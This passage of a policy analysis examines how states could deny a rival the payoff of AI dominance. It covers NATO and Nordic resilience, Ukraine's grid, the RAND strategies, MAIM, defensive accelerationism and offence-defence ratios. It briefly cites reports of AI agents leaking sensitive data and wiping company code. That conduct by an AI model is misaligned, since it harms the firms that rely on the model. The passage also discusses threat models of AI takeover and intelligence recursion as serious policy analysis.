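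Changes in the attacker's behaviour would be more useful evidence. Researchers could check whether attempted attacks on one kind of target fell after its owners improved their defences, and whether attempts on other targets rose at the same time. Internal records would be better still, such as a memo in which a planner rejects an attack because the power would be back within hours, but these may only come to light decades later, if at all. In the meantime, a run of failed attacks can show that defences limit harm, which is easier to establish than deterrence.

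This uncertainty makes resilience harder to defend politically, because a government is unlikely to be able to say precisely what ten years of stockpiles have prevented. GPPi lists a "preparedness paradox" among the obstacles to resilience in NATO. The term usually refers to preparations that work so well that the danger seems exaggerated afterwards, which makes the next round harder to fund.

### What Ukraine adds

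The evidence from Ukraine is clearer, because Russia has attacked the country openly and repeatedly. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. Manual operation reduced the first attack's effect, but it did not deter hackers from attacking the Ukrainian grid again a year later.

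The full-scale invasion of February 2022 was a much larger failure of deterrence. Russia appears to have expected Kyiv to fall within days. If so, it badly underestimated how well Ukraine's government, army and public services would hold up. Ukraine's resilience could not deter the invasion because Russia did not believe in it beforehand.

From October 2022 Russia fired missiles and drones at Ukraine's power grid. Ukraine kept much of its society running with repair crews, generators, imported equipment and electricity from the European grid, to which it had connected three weeks after the invasion began. Local authorities opened thousands of centres where people could warm up and charge their phones. The strikes caused great hardship but did not make Ukraine accept Russia's terms, and in this sense resilience denied Russia much of the payoff of coercion.

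Russia nevertheless attacked the grid again in later winters, and in 2024 it concentrated on power stations, which take much longer to replace than transformers. It may have hoped that Ukraine would eventually give in. The attacks also served other aims, such as hindering arms production and forcing Ukraine to use up scarce air defence missiles. An attacker with several aims may continue after failing at one of them.

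Ukraine's endurance depended on foreign money, spare parts and air defences as well as civil resilience. Resilience did not deter the invasion or stop the later strikes, but it helped Ukraine resist coercion, which is what a state facing a rival's AI lead would most need to do.

### The dispute over calling this deterrence

Michael Rühle, who then headed NATO's work on hybrid challenges and energy security, objected to the growing use of the word "deterrence" for everything from cable-cutting to fake news. He argues in *In Defense of Deterrence* (2020) that some researchers stretch the concept beyond recognition. He describes military deterrence as seeking to prevent an opponent from using force to achieve its political aims. He warns that if governments also expect deterrence to stop every hostile act, it is almost certain to fail at some level.

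Rühle also doubts that many of the proposed threats are believable, because a government may decide that closing a bank account or launching a counter-cyberattack would hurt its own economy more than a minor attack did. He therefore objects mainly to ambitious schemes of punishment and tailored threats. He accepts that more resilient energy or computer networks are a kind of deterrence by denial, but he does not think deterrence is their main purpose. Resilience means assuming that attacks will happen and preparing people to recover from them. He suggests that it may be a more useful idea than deterrence for most non-military threats.

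Prior had made the case for the broader usage two years earlier. He argues that terrorists and hybrid attackers are often strongly focused on a goal, so repeated failure to achieve it damages their cause. Resilience can then deter them by removing suitable targets. Like any deterrent, it needs commitment, capability and communication, and he thinks communication is possibly the hardest. His own attempt to measure resilience shows this difficulty. He built an index from data on democracy, trust in government and sustainable development, and called the results very simple. A country could score well on this index without having physical reserves such as spare transformers.

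Prior also concedes that only the future will show whether NATO's work on resilience deters threats. He explains how resilience could deter them but gives no cases in which it did.

Rusinaitė's account of deterrence partly answers Rühle's objection. She expects deterrence to leave the attacker less room to act and reduce the effect of its attacks over time, not to prevent every hostile act. By this standard, a year with ten minor incidents could count as a success if there would otherwise have been fifty serious ones. The standard is more realistic but also harder to fail, because after almost any number of attacks a government could claim that there might have been more. Governments would need to say in advance what improvement they expect.

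The disagreement is partly about words, because Rühle and Prior both want more resilience, but it has practical consequences. A government that believes its stockpiles deter attacks might neglect its armed forces, while one that values stockpiles only for recovery might keep them secret and lose any deterrent effect they could have had.

### What carries over to AI

The Nordic and NATO measures would help against many uses of a rival's AI because they protect services whatever disrupts them. A government that fears AI-enabled coercion could therefore use NATO's seven requirements as a first checklist.

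Shared duties also apply here, since private firms run the software and cloud services these systems depend on. Finland requires importers to keep several months' supply of certain drugs, and a government could similarly require cloud providers to keep offline copies of hospital and pension records.

Exercises would have to become harder, because a capable AI might attack several of NATO's seven areas at the same time, and NATO notes that trouble in one area can spread to others. The AI might also attack many countries at once. Ukraine could import transformers because its neighbours' grids were intact. If ten countries needed the same equipment in the same week, their mutual aid agreements would help much less.

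A country defending against AI dominance would lack some of the conditions that have helped the Nordic states. Finland has known for generations which neighbour it has to prepare for, and has studied that neighbour's methods closely. Rusinaitė regards such knowledge as central to deterring hybrid threats. A country facing AI dominance may not know who will lead, or which weaknesses the leader's systems will find.

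A shelter built in the 1970s still protects people from many of today's bombs, but a software defence can lose its value as soon as an AI finds a new flaw. NATO's timetable suits slow-moving threats. Its members have until 2035 to reach the spending target, and the summit declaration schedules its first review for 2029.

The costs differ too. Rusinaitė notes that AI makes disruption cheaper and more efficient, so a state that already has a lead could be even harder to deter from small attacks than Russia has been. But building that lead is enormously expensive. A government might go ahead with a cheap act of sabotage even if it expected a disappointing payoff, yet still hesitate to spend hundreds of billions on a capability that would bring it little power abroad. Europe's experience with hybrid attacks offers little evidence about that decision.

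Finally, powerful armed forces back up Nordic civil defences. Since Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, these have included the forces of the whole alliance. Russia has to consider that a severe attack on Finland's grid could bring a military response. Such backing would help against a Chinese lead in AI. It would be much less reliable if the United States took the lead and used it to pressure its allies, because NATO depends heavily on American forces.

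## Resilience strategies proposed for the AI race

NATO and the Nordic states prepared mainly for attacks by Russia. In 2026, researchers at RAND suggested three ways to apply resilience to the AI race. Michael Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium, and David Frelinger and Karl Mueller call theirs AGI Rideout. Brian Jackson argues that resilience would help a country gain more from AI. They write chiefly for the United States, which is more likely to lead in AI than to trail a rival.

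### Mazarr's objections to MAIM

Mazarr offers his strategy as an alternative to MAIM, to which he has four main objections:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, so a threat to do so is not believable.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
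- A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to block the attack, so the threat may not deter a fast racer.
- Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and could start a war by mistake.

The objection about targets applies more to missile strikes than to hacking. But if hacking can only delay a determined rival, as MIRI argues, the threat would depend on strikes that Mazarr does not find credible.

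### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr builds his strategy from four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States also avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
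- **Intelligence and awareness.** The United States tracks AI progress in China and elsewhere, looks for signs of misuse or loss of control, and learns to identify who is behind an attack.
- **Staying close in AI.** It keeps investing in AI and in its use across the economy, so that it never falls decisively behind.
- **Society-wide resilience.** It protects its AI facilities, but also its infrastructure and population, with far better cybersecurity, public training and plans for working through disruption. Mazarr regards this as the centrepiece.

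The elements support each other. Suppose a Chinese AI becomes much better at finding software flaws. American intelligence notices, and hospitals work offline while American developers, a few months behind, use their own AI to find and fix many of the same flaws. The promise of restraint gives China less reason to attack American AI projects while they catch up.

Mazarr compares resilience to the guaranteed retaliation that he credits with preventing nuclear war during the Cold War. Neither superpower could gain from striking first, because the other could still hit back. He argues that MAIM, which relies on preemption, reverses this logic. In his scheme, a resilient United States could absorb an AI-enabled attack and retaliate with a wide range of tools.

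Under the analogy, resilience partly becomes a way to support punishment. A hospital generator keeps patients alive but does nothing to the attacker, so the United States would still need a credible way to retaliate. If its cities still have power and water, the government has time to work out who attacked and choose a response, and an attacker can't count on paralysing it.

The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually. Mazarr expects "a thousand incremental steps", spread over a longer period than many advocates predict. He also expects uneven progress, because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Discoveries would still need validation, and new products would need factories. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest. The greater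 danger would be a series of separate harms, such as a small group making a pathogen, that bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent.

Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift might still attack. He thinks most reports show that Chinese experts see a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

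### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, forces "ride out" an attack if they survive it and can still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to ride out the whole transition to AGI, including attacks on its AI industry and the arrival of new AI-enabled weapons.

*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog review, describes five assumptions behind an all-out race as fragile: the United States would have to reach AGI first, benefit quickly, keep its lead and cope with the social disruption, and its rivals would have to refrain from attacking in the meantime. Each assumption may be plausible, but a strategy that needs all five is risky. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about one in three.

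In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says the assets that need protection include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the models themselves. People need protection too, since an attacker could kill, bribe or threaten researchers and investors. Defenders can intercept attacks, hide or disguise targets, harden them, or duplicate them, perhaps in allied countries, so that no single loss stops the work.

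Mueller acknowledges that most of these burdens come early, and that some involve slower AI development. An attacker can also target whatever remains unprotected. Even if a data centre is surrounded by air defences, an attacker could disable it by destroying the nearest substation. He adds that China may not want to attack at all. It could let the Americans reach AGI first and then try to use the technology better, in which case its priority would be spying.

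According to the *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT*, Frelinger and Mueller propose two new bodies to counter AI-enabled weapons. A National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up the development of countermeasures. For example, if the center learned that a rival was training drone swarms to attack air bases, the agency might commission decoys and interceptors.

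The review objects that the strategy treats a rival's approach to AGI as too hard to detect, yet relies on detecting dangerous applications in time. A reasonable answer is that testing and manufacturing a physical weapon, such as a drone swarm, leaves more traces than training a model does, but this answer is much weaker for cyberweapons. The review also warns that new defence bureaucracies often slow decisions down, and doubts that the strategy would be as cheap as claimed.

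### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures interact in ways that nobody foresees. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Jackson cites news reports of agents leaking sensitive information and wiping companies' code, and a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

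Jackson measures success by net benefit, which is what a country gains from AI minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption. He describes the race to build advanced AI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries accumulate net benefits. In his illustration, the runner-up in the sprint has losses just 5% lower than the winner's and eventually overtakes it in the marathon.

How long this takes depends on how costly AI turns out to be. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that AI benefits each country by 100 a year and that the winner starts three years early.

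| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | Years until the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 243 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | About 4 |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience therefore matters a lot if AI's costs nearly cancel its benefits, but very little if AI is mostly beneficial. The table leaves out the winner's development costs, which Jackson expects to be heavy, but it also leaves out any extra growth from the winner's head start.

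Jackson argues for resilience on competitive grounds that don't depend on a rival noticing the defences or changing its plans. He observes that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage.

His measures could even encourage racing. In the simple model above, a state that copes better with accidents gains more at home (a higher D) and brings less danger on itself (a lower K). But leaders who believed they could benefit from coming second would have less reason to hurry.

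### Protecting the AI industry or protecting society

| | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout | Jackson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The AI industry and society as a whole | The AI industry, and the country against new weapons | Firms, infrastructure and the public |
| What it aims to deter | Preventive war and AI-enabled attacks | AI-fuelled conflict | Nothing in particular |
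| Effect on a rival's pace | None intended | None intended | None intended, though a careless rival may lose ground |

Only the measures that protect society reduce the payoff of AI dominance. If the leading state guards its AI industry, its rival may become more afraid. If the Chinese government could no longer sabotage American projects, it would have one fewer way to prevent American dominance, so it might race harder, or attack before the new defences were ready. Guarding the trailing state's industry is more likely to reduce the danger of dominance, because it helps that state stay close to the leader.

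Most countries have no frontier AI industry to protect. Portugal, for example, would gain little from hardened data centres in Texas unless it could rely on the United States to defend it. It could still adopt the society-wide part of Mazarr's strategy and many of Jackson's measures.

### Forecasts of a faster arrival

These strategies need time. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. He assumed that major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects a much faster transition.

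In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

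Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that a combined score from many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues conclude that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

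The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November they estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

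Forecasts differ on how much time is left. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A government can't safely assume these forecasts are wrong when it plans its defences, even though many people doubt them.

The forecasts are compatible with part of Mazarr's premise, since progress may well come in small steps. METR's figures show progress speeding up, but without a sudden jump. Yet if a thousand small steps happen within a year, an electricity company may still be waiting at the end of that year for transformers it ordered at the start.

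Progress may also remain uneven. Most of the tests behind METR's figures have clear goals and checkable results, so they are weaker evidence about AI's progress in strategy or manufacturing. This unevenness does little to help defenders, because software is also easy to check, and AI could become excellent at cyberattacks long before it can speed up the production of spare parts. If AI does outperform experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, much of the unevenness in office and research work will have disappeared.

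Mazarr's argument about the delay between discovery and use is better supported. James Fearon, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that an idea for a weapon requires engineering, production and training before it can be used in war. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not lead to new missile defences being deployed that year, but it might produce new cyberattacks, which don't require a factory.

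### The reply from MAIM's defenders

In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered several objections to MAIM that Mazarr and two colleagues had first raised. They take seriously the danger that a state only months ahead might hand AI research over entirely to AI, which they call an "intelligence recursion", and reach superintelligence before its rival could catch up. Mazarr considers this unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat the start of a recursion as grounds for sabotage. They say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

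They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. If states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, they think it is better to discuss the limits in advance and develop inspections. They oppose heavy hardening of AI projects, which they say would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation".

This is a serious objection to AGI Rideout and to Mazarr's plans to hide and disperse AI facilities. It does not apply to protecting hospitals, vaccine supplies or power grids, because a state could do that and still leave its data centres exposed to sabotage. The forecasters' own plan also relies on leaving data centres exposed. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

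METR's work suggests that a recursion would be hard to identify from outside. Even with internal data and interviews, METR could only guess how much of the acceleration AI had caused. A foreign intelligence service would have more trouble judging whether humans still played a meaningful part in the research. The intelligence plans of Mazarr and of Frelinger and Mueller have the same problem, though less severely.

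### If a lead opens within months

If one state's AI began to pull ahead in mid-2027 and its rivals had six months before it could seriously threaten them, promises of restraint would come under great strain. A government that expected permanent subjugation would have little reason to keep them. The trailing state could not catch up simply by investing more, but it might steal what it needed. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Better security at the leading laboratories would make such theft harder and so prolong a dangerous lead.

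Staying close to the leader in AI may therefore matter more than Mazarr's emphasis on resilience suggests. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that even nuclear deterrents only give more time to a state without a comparable AI base. Society-wide resilience would also give the state more time, but mostly through what it had already built. In six months, hospitals could rehearse working on paper and utilities could make offline copies of their control software, but few countries could build power stations or train thousands of engineers.

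The success of AGI Rideout would depend heavily on whether the United States led the AI race. With a lead, it could protect its data centres and use its superior AI to design countermeasures, much as Frelinger and Mueller intend, but if it trailed, it might preserve its data centres and still fall further behind each month. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and warns that states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. A new response agency would not remove that disadvantage.

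The AI race can be the marathon Jackson describes only if the early leader lets its rivals continue. A state able to shut down its rivals' AI programmes could end the race early, however well they managed accidents. If no state did this, rapid deployment would make Jackson's advice more valuable, because companies would be connecting ports and payment systems to AI they had tested for only a few months. A country that could switch off these systems' AI and carry on would lose less when the AI failed.

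## Defensive accelerationism and the offence-defence balance

If a lead in AI could open within months, countries would need to have built their defences beforehand. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, has called for such defences since 2023, though he did not have a particular rival in mind. His programme, defensive accelerationism (d/acc), also requires that people be able to use these defences without giving more power to a central authority.

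### What the "d" stands for

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, presented d/acc as a more selective version of "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. He agrees that delay is very costly, but thinks that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. The "d" has several meanings:

- Defensive technology helps people protect themselves. If laboratories can make vaccines quickly, governments have less reason to go after people who spread a disease.
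- Decentralised protection does not depend on one controlling body. A school can filter its own air without waiting for a health ministry.
- Democratic tools help communities decide things together. One example is pol.is, software that finds points of agreement between groups that otherwise disagree.
- Differential development means choosing which technologies to speed up and which to discourage.

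Buterin believes easy defence and free government support each other. He credits mountains with helping Switzerland, a country with powerful cantons and referendums on major questions, to survive. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest. Afghanistan shows that mountains alone don't produce democracy, but people who can protect themselves have less need of a strongman.

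He divides defensive technology into four fields:

| Field | Some of his examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet, solar power and batteries, ways to live without long supply chains |
| Biological | Air filters, wastewater testing, fast open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true |
| Information | Prediction markets, fact-checking notes that appear only if users across the political spectrum approve them |

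He separates the last two by asking whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They usually would if someone broke into a bank account, but often would not if someone posted a misleading claim about an election.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains why he wants to combine defence, decentralisation and technological acceleration. If everyone had powerful technology but no defences, a would-be protector could take over permanently. If a central authority ran the defences, it could cause the disaster itself. He points out that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, although the pandemic's origin is still disputed. If people pursued decentralised defence while holding back technology, they would lose the benefits of growth, and anyone who cheated would get ahead.

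The same essay describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. People carry air testers that can detect the new virus after a software update, and most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together with the filters, this shrinks the outbreak without a lockdown order.

### Buterin's objection to a race by the "good guys"

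In March 2026 Buterin distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation to which he had made a large donation. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his warning that political campaigning on AI safety might encourage authoritarian rule or provoke global resistance if governments and companies fought to control the technology.

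Buterin (2026) applied the same worry to AI companies on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, which criticises "Plan C", a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, companies that care about safety would build as large a lead as possible, pause together when AI was about to become truly dangerous, and work on making one system safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up.

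Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases a group that considers itself good tries to build the dangerous technology first. He prefers what Alexander once called asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, whereas a lead in AI helps whoever holds it.

According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin also expects that several laboratories following Plan C would see each other as dangerous and start an arms race. His alternative combines public access to AI models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

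Public models could reduce what a country gains at home from winning the AI race, a motive that other countries' defences don't affect. If a hospital or factory anywhere can download a model nearly as good as the leader's, its country loses less by coming second. But the leader can keep its best model private, and criminals can also use public models.

### Where d/acc and payoff denial agree and conflict

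Payoff denial is meant to convince one particular government that AI dominance is not worth pursuing. Buterin has a broader aim. He wants technology that protects people from any attacker, including criminal gangs, foreign armies and their own governments, without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A defence ministry that ran every part of a payoff denial strategy could succeed in making its rival give up on dominance, yet might itself become a new danger by Buterin's standards.

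Secure open software suits both aims. The same encryption library might protect a hospital in Lisbon and a power company in Shanghai. Engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and publish the proof along with the code. Anyone can then check the proof and use the library without trusting its makers. This protects patients from criminals and makes it harder for China and its rivals to coerce each other. In the simple model above, that kind of mutual resilience allowed a state to stop racing. However, governments' own intelligence agencies would lose a way into foreign systems.

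Secret state defences are harder to reconcile with d/acc. Suppose a government installs a classified AI system that inspects all traffic on the country's networks and blocks attacks before they reach the power grid. A rival would have less to gain from attacking, but the system could also read every citizen's messages. Buterin fears that surveillance and AI could let a political elite of 500 people keep tight control of a whole country, because watching everyone would no longer take much human attention.

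Secrecy also weakens payoff denial, because a rival can't take into account a defence it doesn't know about. The government could publish the system's design and let independent engineers and judges inspect its use, while keeping secret the clues it uses to recognise an attack. That would reduce the conflict between secrecy and openness, though citizens would still depend on a central system that a later government might abuse.

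The two programmes also tend to pay for defences in different ways. A state can fund them through taxes or order companies to build them. Buterin suggests holding the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over while causing a catastrophe. If an AI attacked a water supply through a port's unpatched servers, the port could have to pay damages, which would give it a reason to patch the servers beforehand.

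A government pursuing payoff denial could also adopt this idea, but it would work poorly for the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed what the port or its insurer could pay.

Liability also does little to improve software that nobody sells. A volunteer may maintain a small program that thousands of companies rely on. Buterin's proposed "deep funding" would ask jurors simple questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and use competing AI models to extend their answers to a whole network of projects. The method is meant to direct money to obscure but important work without a central planner. A finance ministry could also pay the volunteer directly, which would be quicker in an emergency.

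### There is more than one offence-defence balance

Both programmes assume that cheaper defence makes attacks less likely. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay from the blog The Course Correct, argues that this is often too simple. It defines the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's cost for a particular attack, so a value above 1 favours defence.

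In its example, the invented country of Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace and would have to spend three times as much on the attack as Nationplace spends on stopping it, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the balance might fall to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population could not defend every valley. A slightly better defence could therefore lead an attacker to pursue a larger aim.

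Now suppose that Nationplace attacks instead. Countryland is flat and exposed, and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so Countryland must spend six times as much on defence as Nationplace spends on offence. The balance in this direction is 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives the compound offence-defence balance, a measure that the essay credits to the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann:

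3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

For each unit that Nationplace spends, Countryland must spend 3 to attack or 6 to defend itself. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, but it does better by attacking. So does Nationplace, which has a sixfold advantage when it attacks and a threefold advantage when it defends. Both countries therefore have an incentive to attack, although an observer who saw only the 3:1 balance would have expected peace.

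Either country could return the compound balance to 1:1 by improving its defences. Countryland could halve its cost of defending itself, which would change 1:6 to 1:3, or Nationplace could make itself twice as expensive to attack, which would change 3:1 to 6:1.

The calculation shows whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources, but not whether a war is worth fighting. Two countries with a compound balance of 1:2 might have nothing to fight over, or might both fear nuclear retaliation. According to the essay, who attacks first, if anyone does, depends on game theory and context. For AI, the ratios would also be hard to measure, because a new model could within weeks change the resources needed for an attack.

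### How a wall can free another enemy

Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which raise the cost of an attack by Nationplace enough to change the 1:6 balance to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3/1 × 1/1, or 3:1, and both countries now have reason to stay on the defensive.

But Countryland has a third neighbour, Stateground, which secretly has highly contagious biological weapons. Stateground has never used them because the disease would have spread back across the border, and Stateground is too poor to protect its own people. The walls keep infected people on Countryland's side, so Stateground can now release the disease with much less danger to itself.

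If the compound balance with Stateground becomes 1:50, the essay suggests combining the two conflicts with a geometric mean:

√(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24, or about 1:4

By this measure, the walls have made the whole system favour attack. The essay acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the method. An ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which would suggest that the system favours defence. Neither average is much use on its own to a government that a single plague could destroy, so it should also look at the worst conflict on its list.

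The essay suggests that Countryland could ally with Stateground, leave the border open enough that a disease would still spread back, or spend the money on biodefence and accept more danger from Nationplace.

Cyber defences could similarly make attackers more reckless. The NotPetya malware, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. If Western countries cut their networks off from Russia's to keep attackers out, self-spreading malware would be less likely to return to Russia, and its makers would have less reason to be careful. Patching the software on both sides protects against the malware without removing the attacker's fear of accidents elsewhere.

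### The critique of "naive defensive acceleration"

The Course Correct uses the term "naive defensive acceleration" for the belief that safety comes mainly from speeding up defensive technology. The essay argues that this approach is unlikely to bring much deterrence, and even less likely to prevent great powers from using AI or biotechnology against each other. It calls for more work on political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate dangers and neutralise threats. It compares today's enthusiasm to the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War, when leaders expected new technology to make attacks fast and decisive.

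This is a fair warning to anyone who treats a defensive label as proof that a technology is safe. It applies less well to Buterin's later writing, which proposes legal liability and a way to pause AI development in an emergency. The essay also supports some defensive work, provided governments consider who might react and how.

The doubt about great powers is the most serious one for payoff denial, because the strategy is aimed at a great power. An invented example can show that defences might backfire, but not how often they do. Defences that fail to deter an attack may still help a country resist coercion, as in Ukraine.

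### The argument that offence will win

A more radical objection to d/acc is that superintelligence will make some attacks so cheap and so hard to stop that no decentralised defence can work. The argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI helps people design weapons that are both cheap and extremely destructive.
2. Training such an AI becomes cheaper every year, so more and more groups can do it.
3. Defenders must prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can choose the weakest point or release two diseases at once.
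4. One weapon without a defence is enough for disaster. A possible example is mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.
5. Someone must therefore stop these weapons from spreading in the first place, and needs overwhelming power over everyone else to do it.

To illustrate with arbitrary numbers, if 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 63%. Defences that stop nine out of ten attempts reduce this to about 10% a year, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is still about 63%. If only ten groups had the technology, the yearly chance would be about 1% even without defences.

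Some people who accept this argument would let the United States and China control superintelligence together. They concede that everyone else would then live at the mercy of two governments, but hope that AI will create so much wealth that even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a good life.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of decentralisation answer that the central authority is itself one of the dangerous groups. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own forces from safety rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity has not historically turned out well. Masnick (2026) agrees in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, but calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust to deliver the alternative.

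Central control also need not mean a monopoly. Buterin's emergency pause would use industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign a renewal each week. Refusing to sign could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The signatures would cover all such chips or none, so no government could easily exempt its own army, and this central power could not favour one country over another. Buterin admits that the pause would only buy time, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

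The claim that offence will dominate is uncertain. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok used historical data to argue that the balance rarely changes. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* agrees with him that much of the debate about defending humanity against a hostile AGI depends on this question. History gives only limited comfort, because cannons made many castles useless and deaths in war depend on diplomacy as well as weapons. The Course Correct's critique also applies to sweeping claims on this side, because AI might favour the attacker in biology and the defender in encrypted communications.

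Buterin's argument is weakest on the balance of power between AI systems. He doubts that many competing superintelligences would keep each other in check for long. Ethereum's developers reduced the share of its most popular node software from over 70% to under 45%, but only through constant deliberate effort. Once AI systems are more powerful than people, he sees nothing that could restore the balance if it were lost. His long-term answer is to merge human minds with AI, starting with brain-computer interfaces, but that is far too distant to help a government that expects a rival to be ahead in 2027.

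Even strict control will probably let some attacks through. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, predicts that safeguards will miss some AI-related incidents. It describes measures to absorb such shocks, including stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. The world would still need these measures if AI were concentrated in two countries.

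The argument from offence dominance is also weaker against payoff denial than against d/acc. Payoff denial has to influence a few governments with territory and wealth to lose, rather than many unknown groups. If unstoppable weapons become cheap, weaker states could threaten the leader with them, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons discourage an American attack. Coercing those states would then be dangerous for the leader, although the deterrent would be punishment rather than denial, and everyone would live with a higher risk of catastrophe.

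## Which advantages defence can deny, and the nuclear case

An AI leader could draw power from many sources, and other states' defences affect some of them much more than others. A hospital in Lisbon can patch its software, for example, but nothing it does will stop a laboratory in California from discovering a better battery. Four questions help to identify the advantages that a defender can deny:

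1. Does the advantage depend on a weakness in the victim, or does it arise at the leader's home? A country can repair its own weaknesses, but it can't stop foreign factories from becoming more productive.
2. Can the defence be in place in time? A hospital can print its patient lists in a day, while a navy needs years to build a submarine.
3. Does one failure undo the defence? A single infected traveller can defeat a border closure, but a country with 50 grain stores can afford to lose one.
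4. Does the defence depend on technology the leader controls? If it runs on the leader's chips, cloud services or AI models, the leader may be able to switch it off.

The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, for seven advantages. A well-prepared country would do better than an unprepared one.

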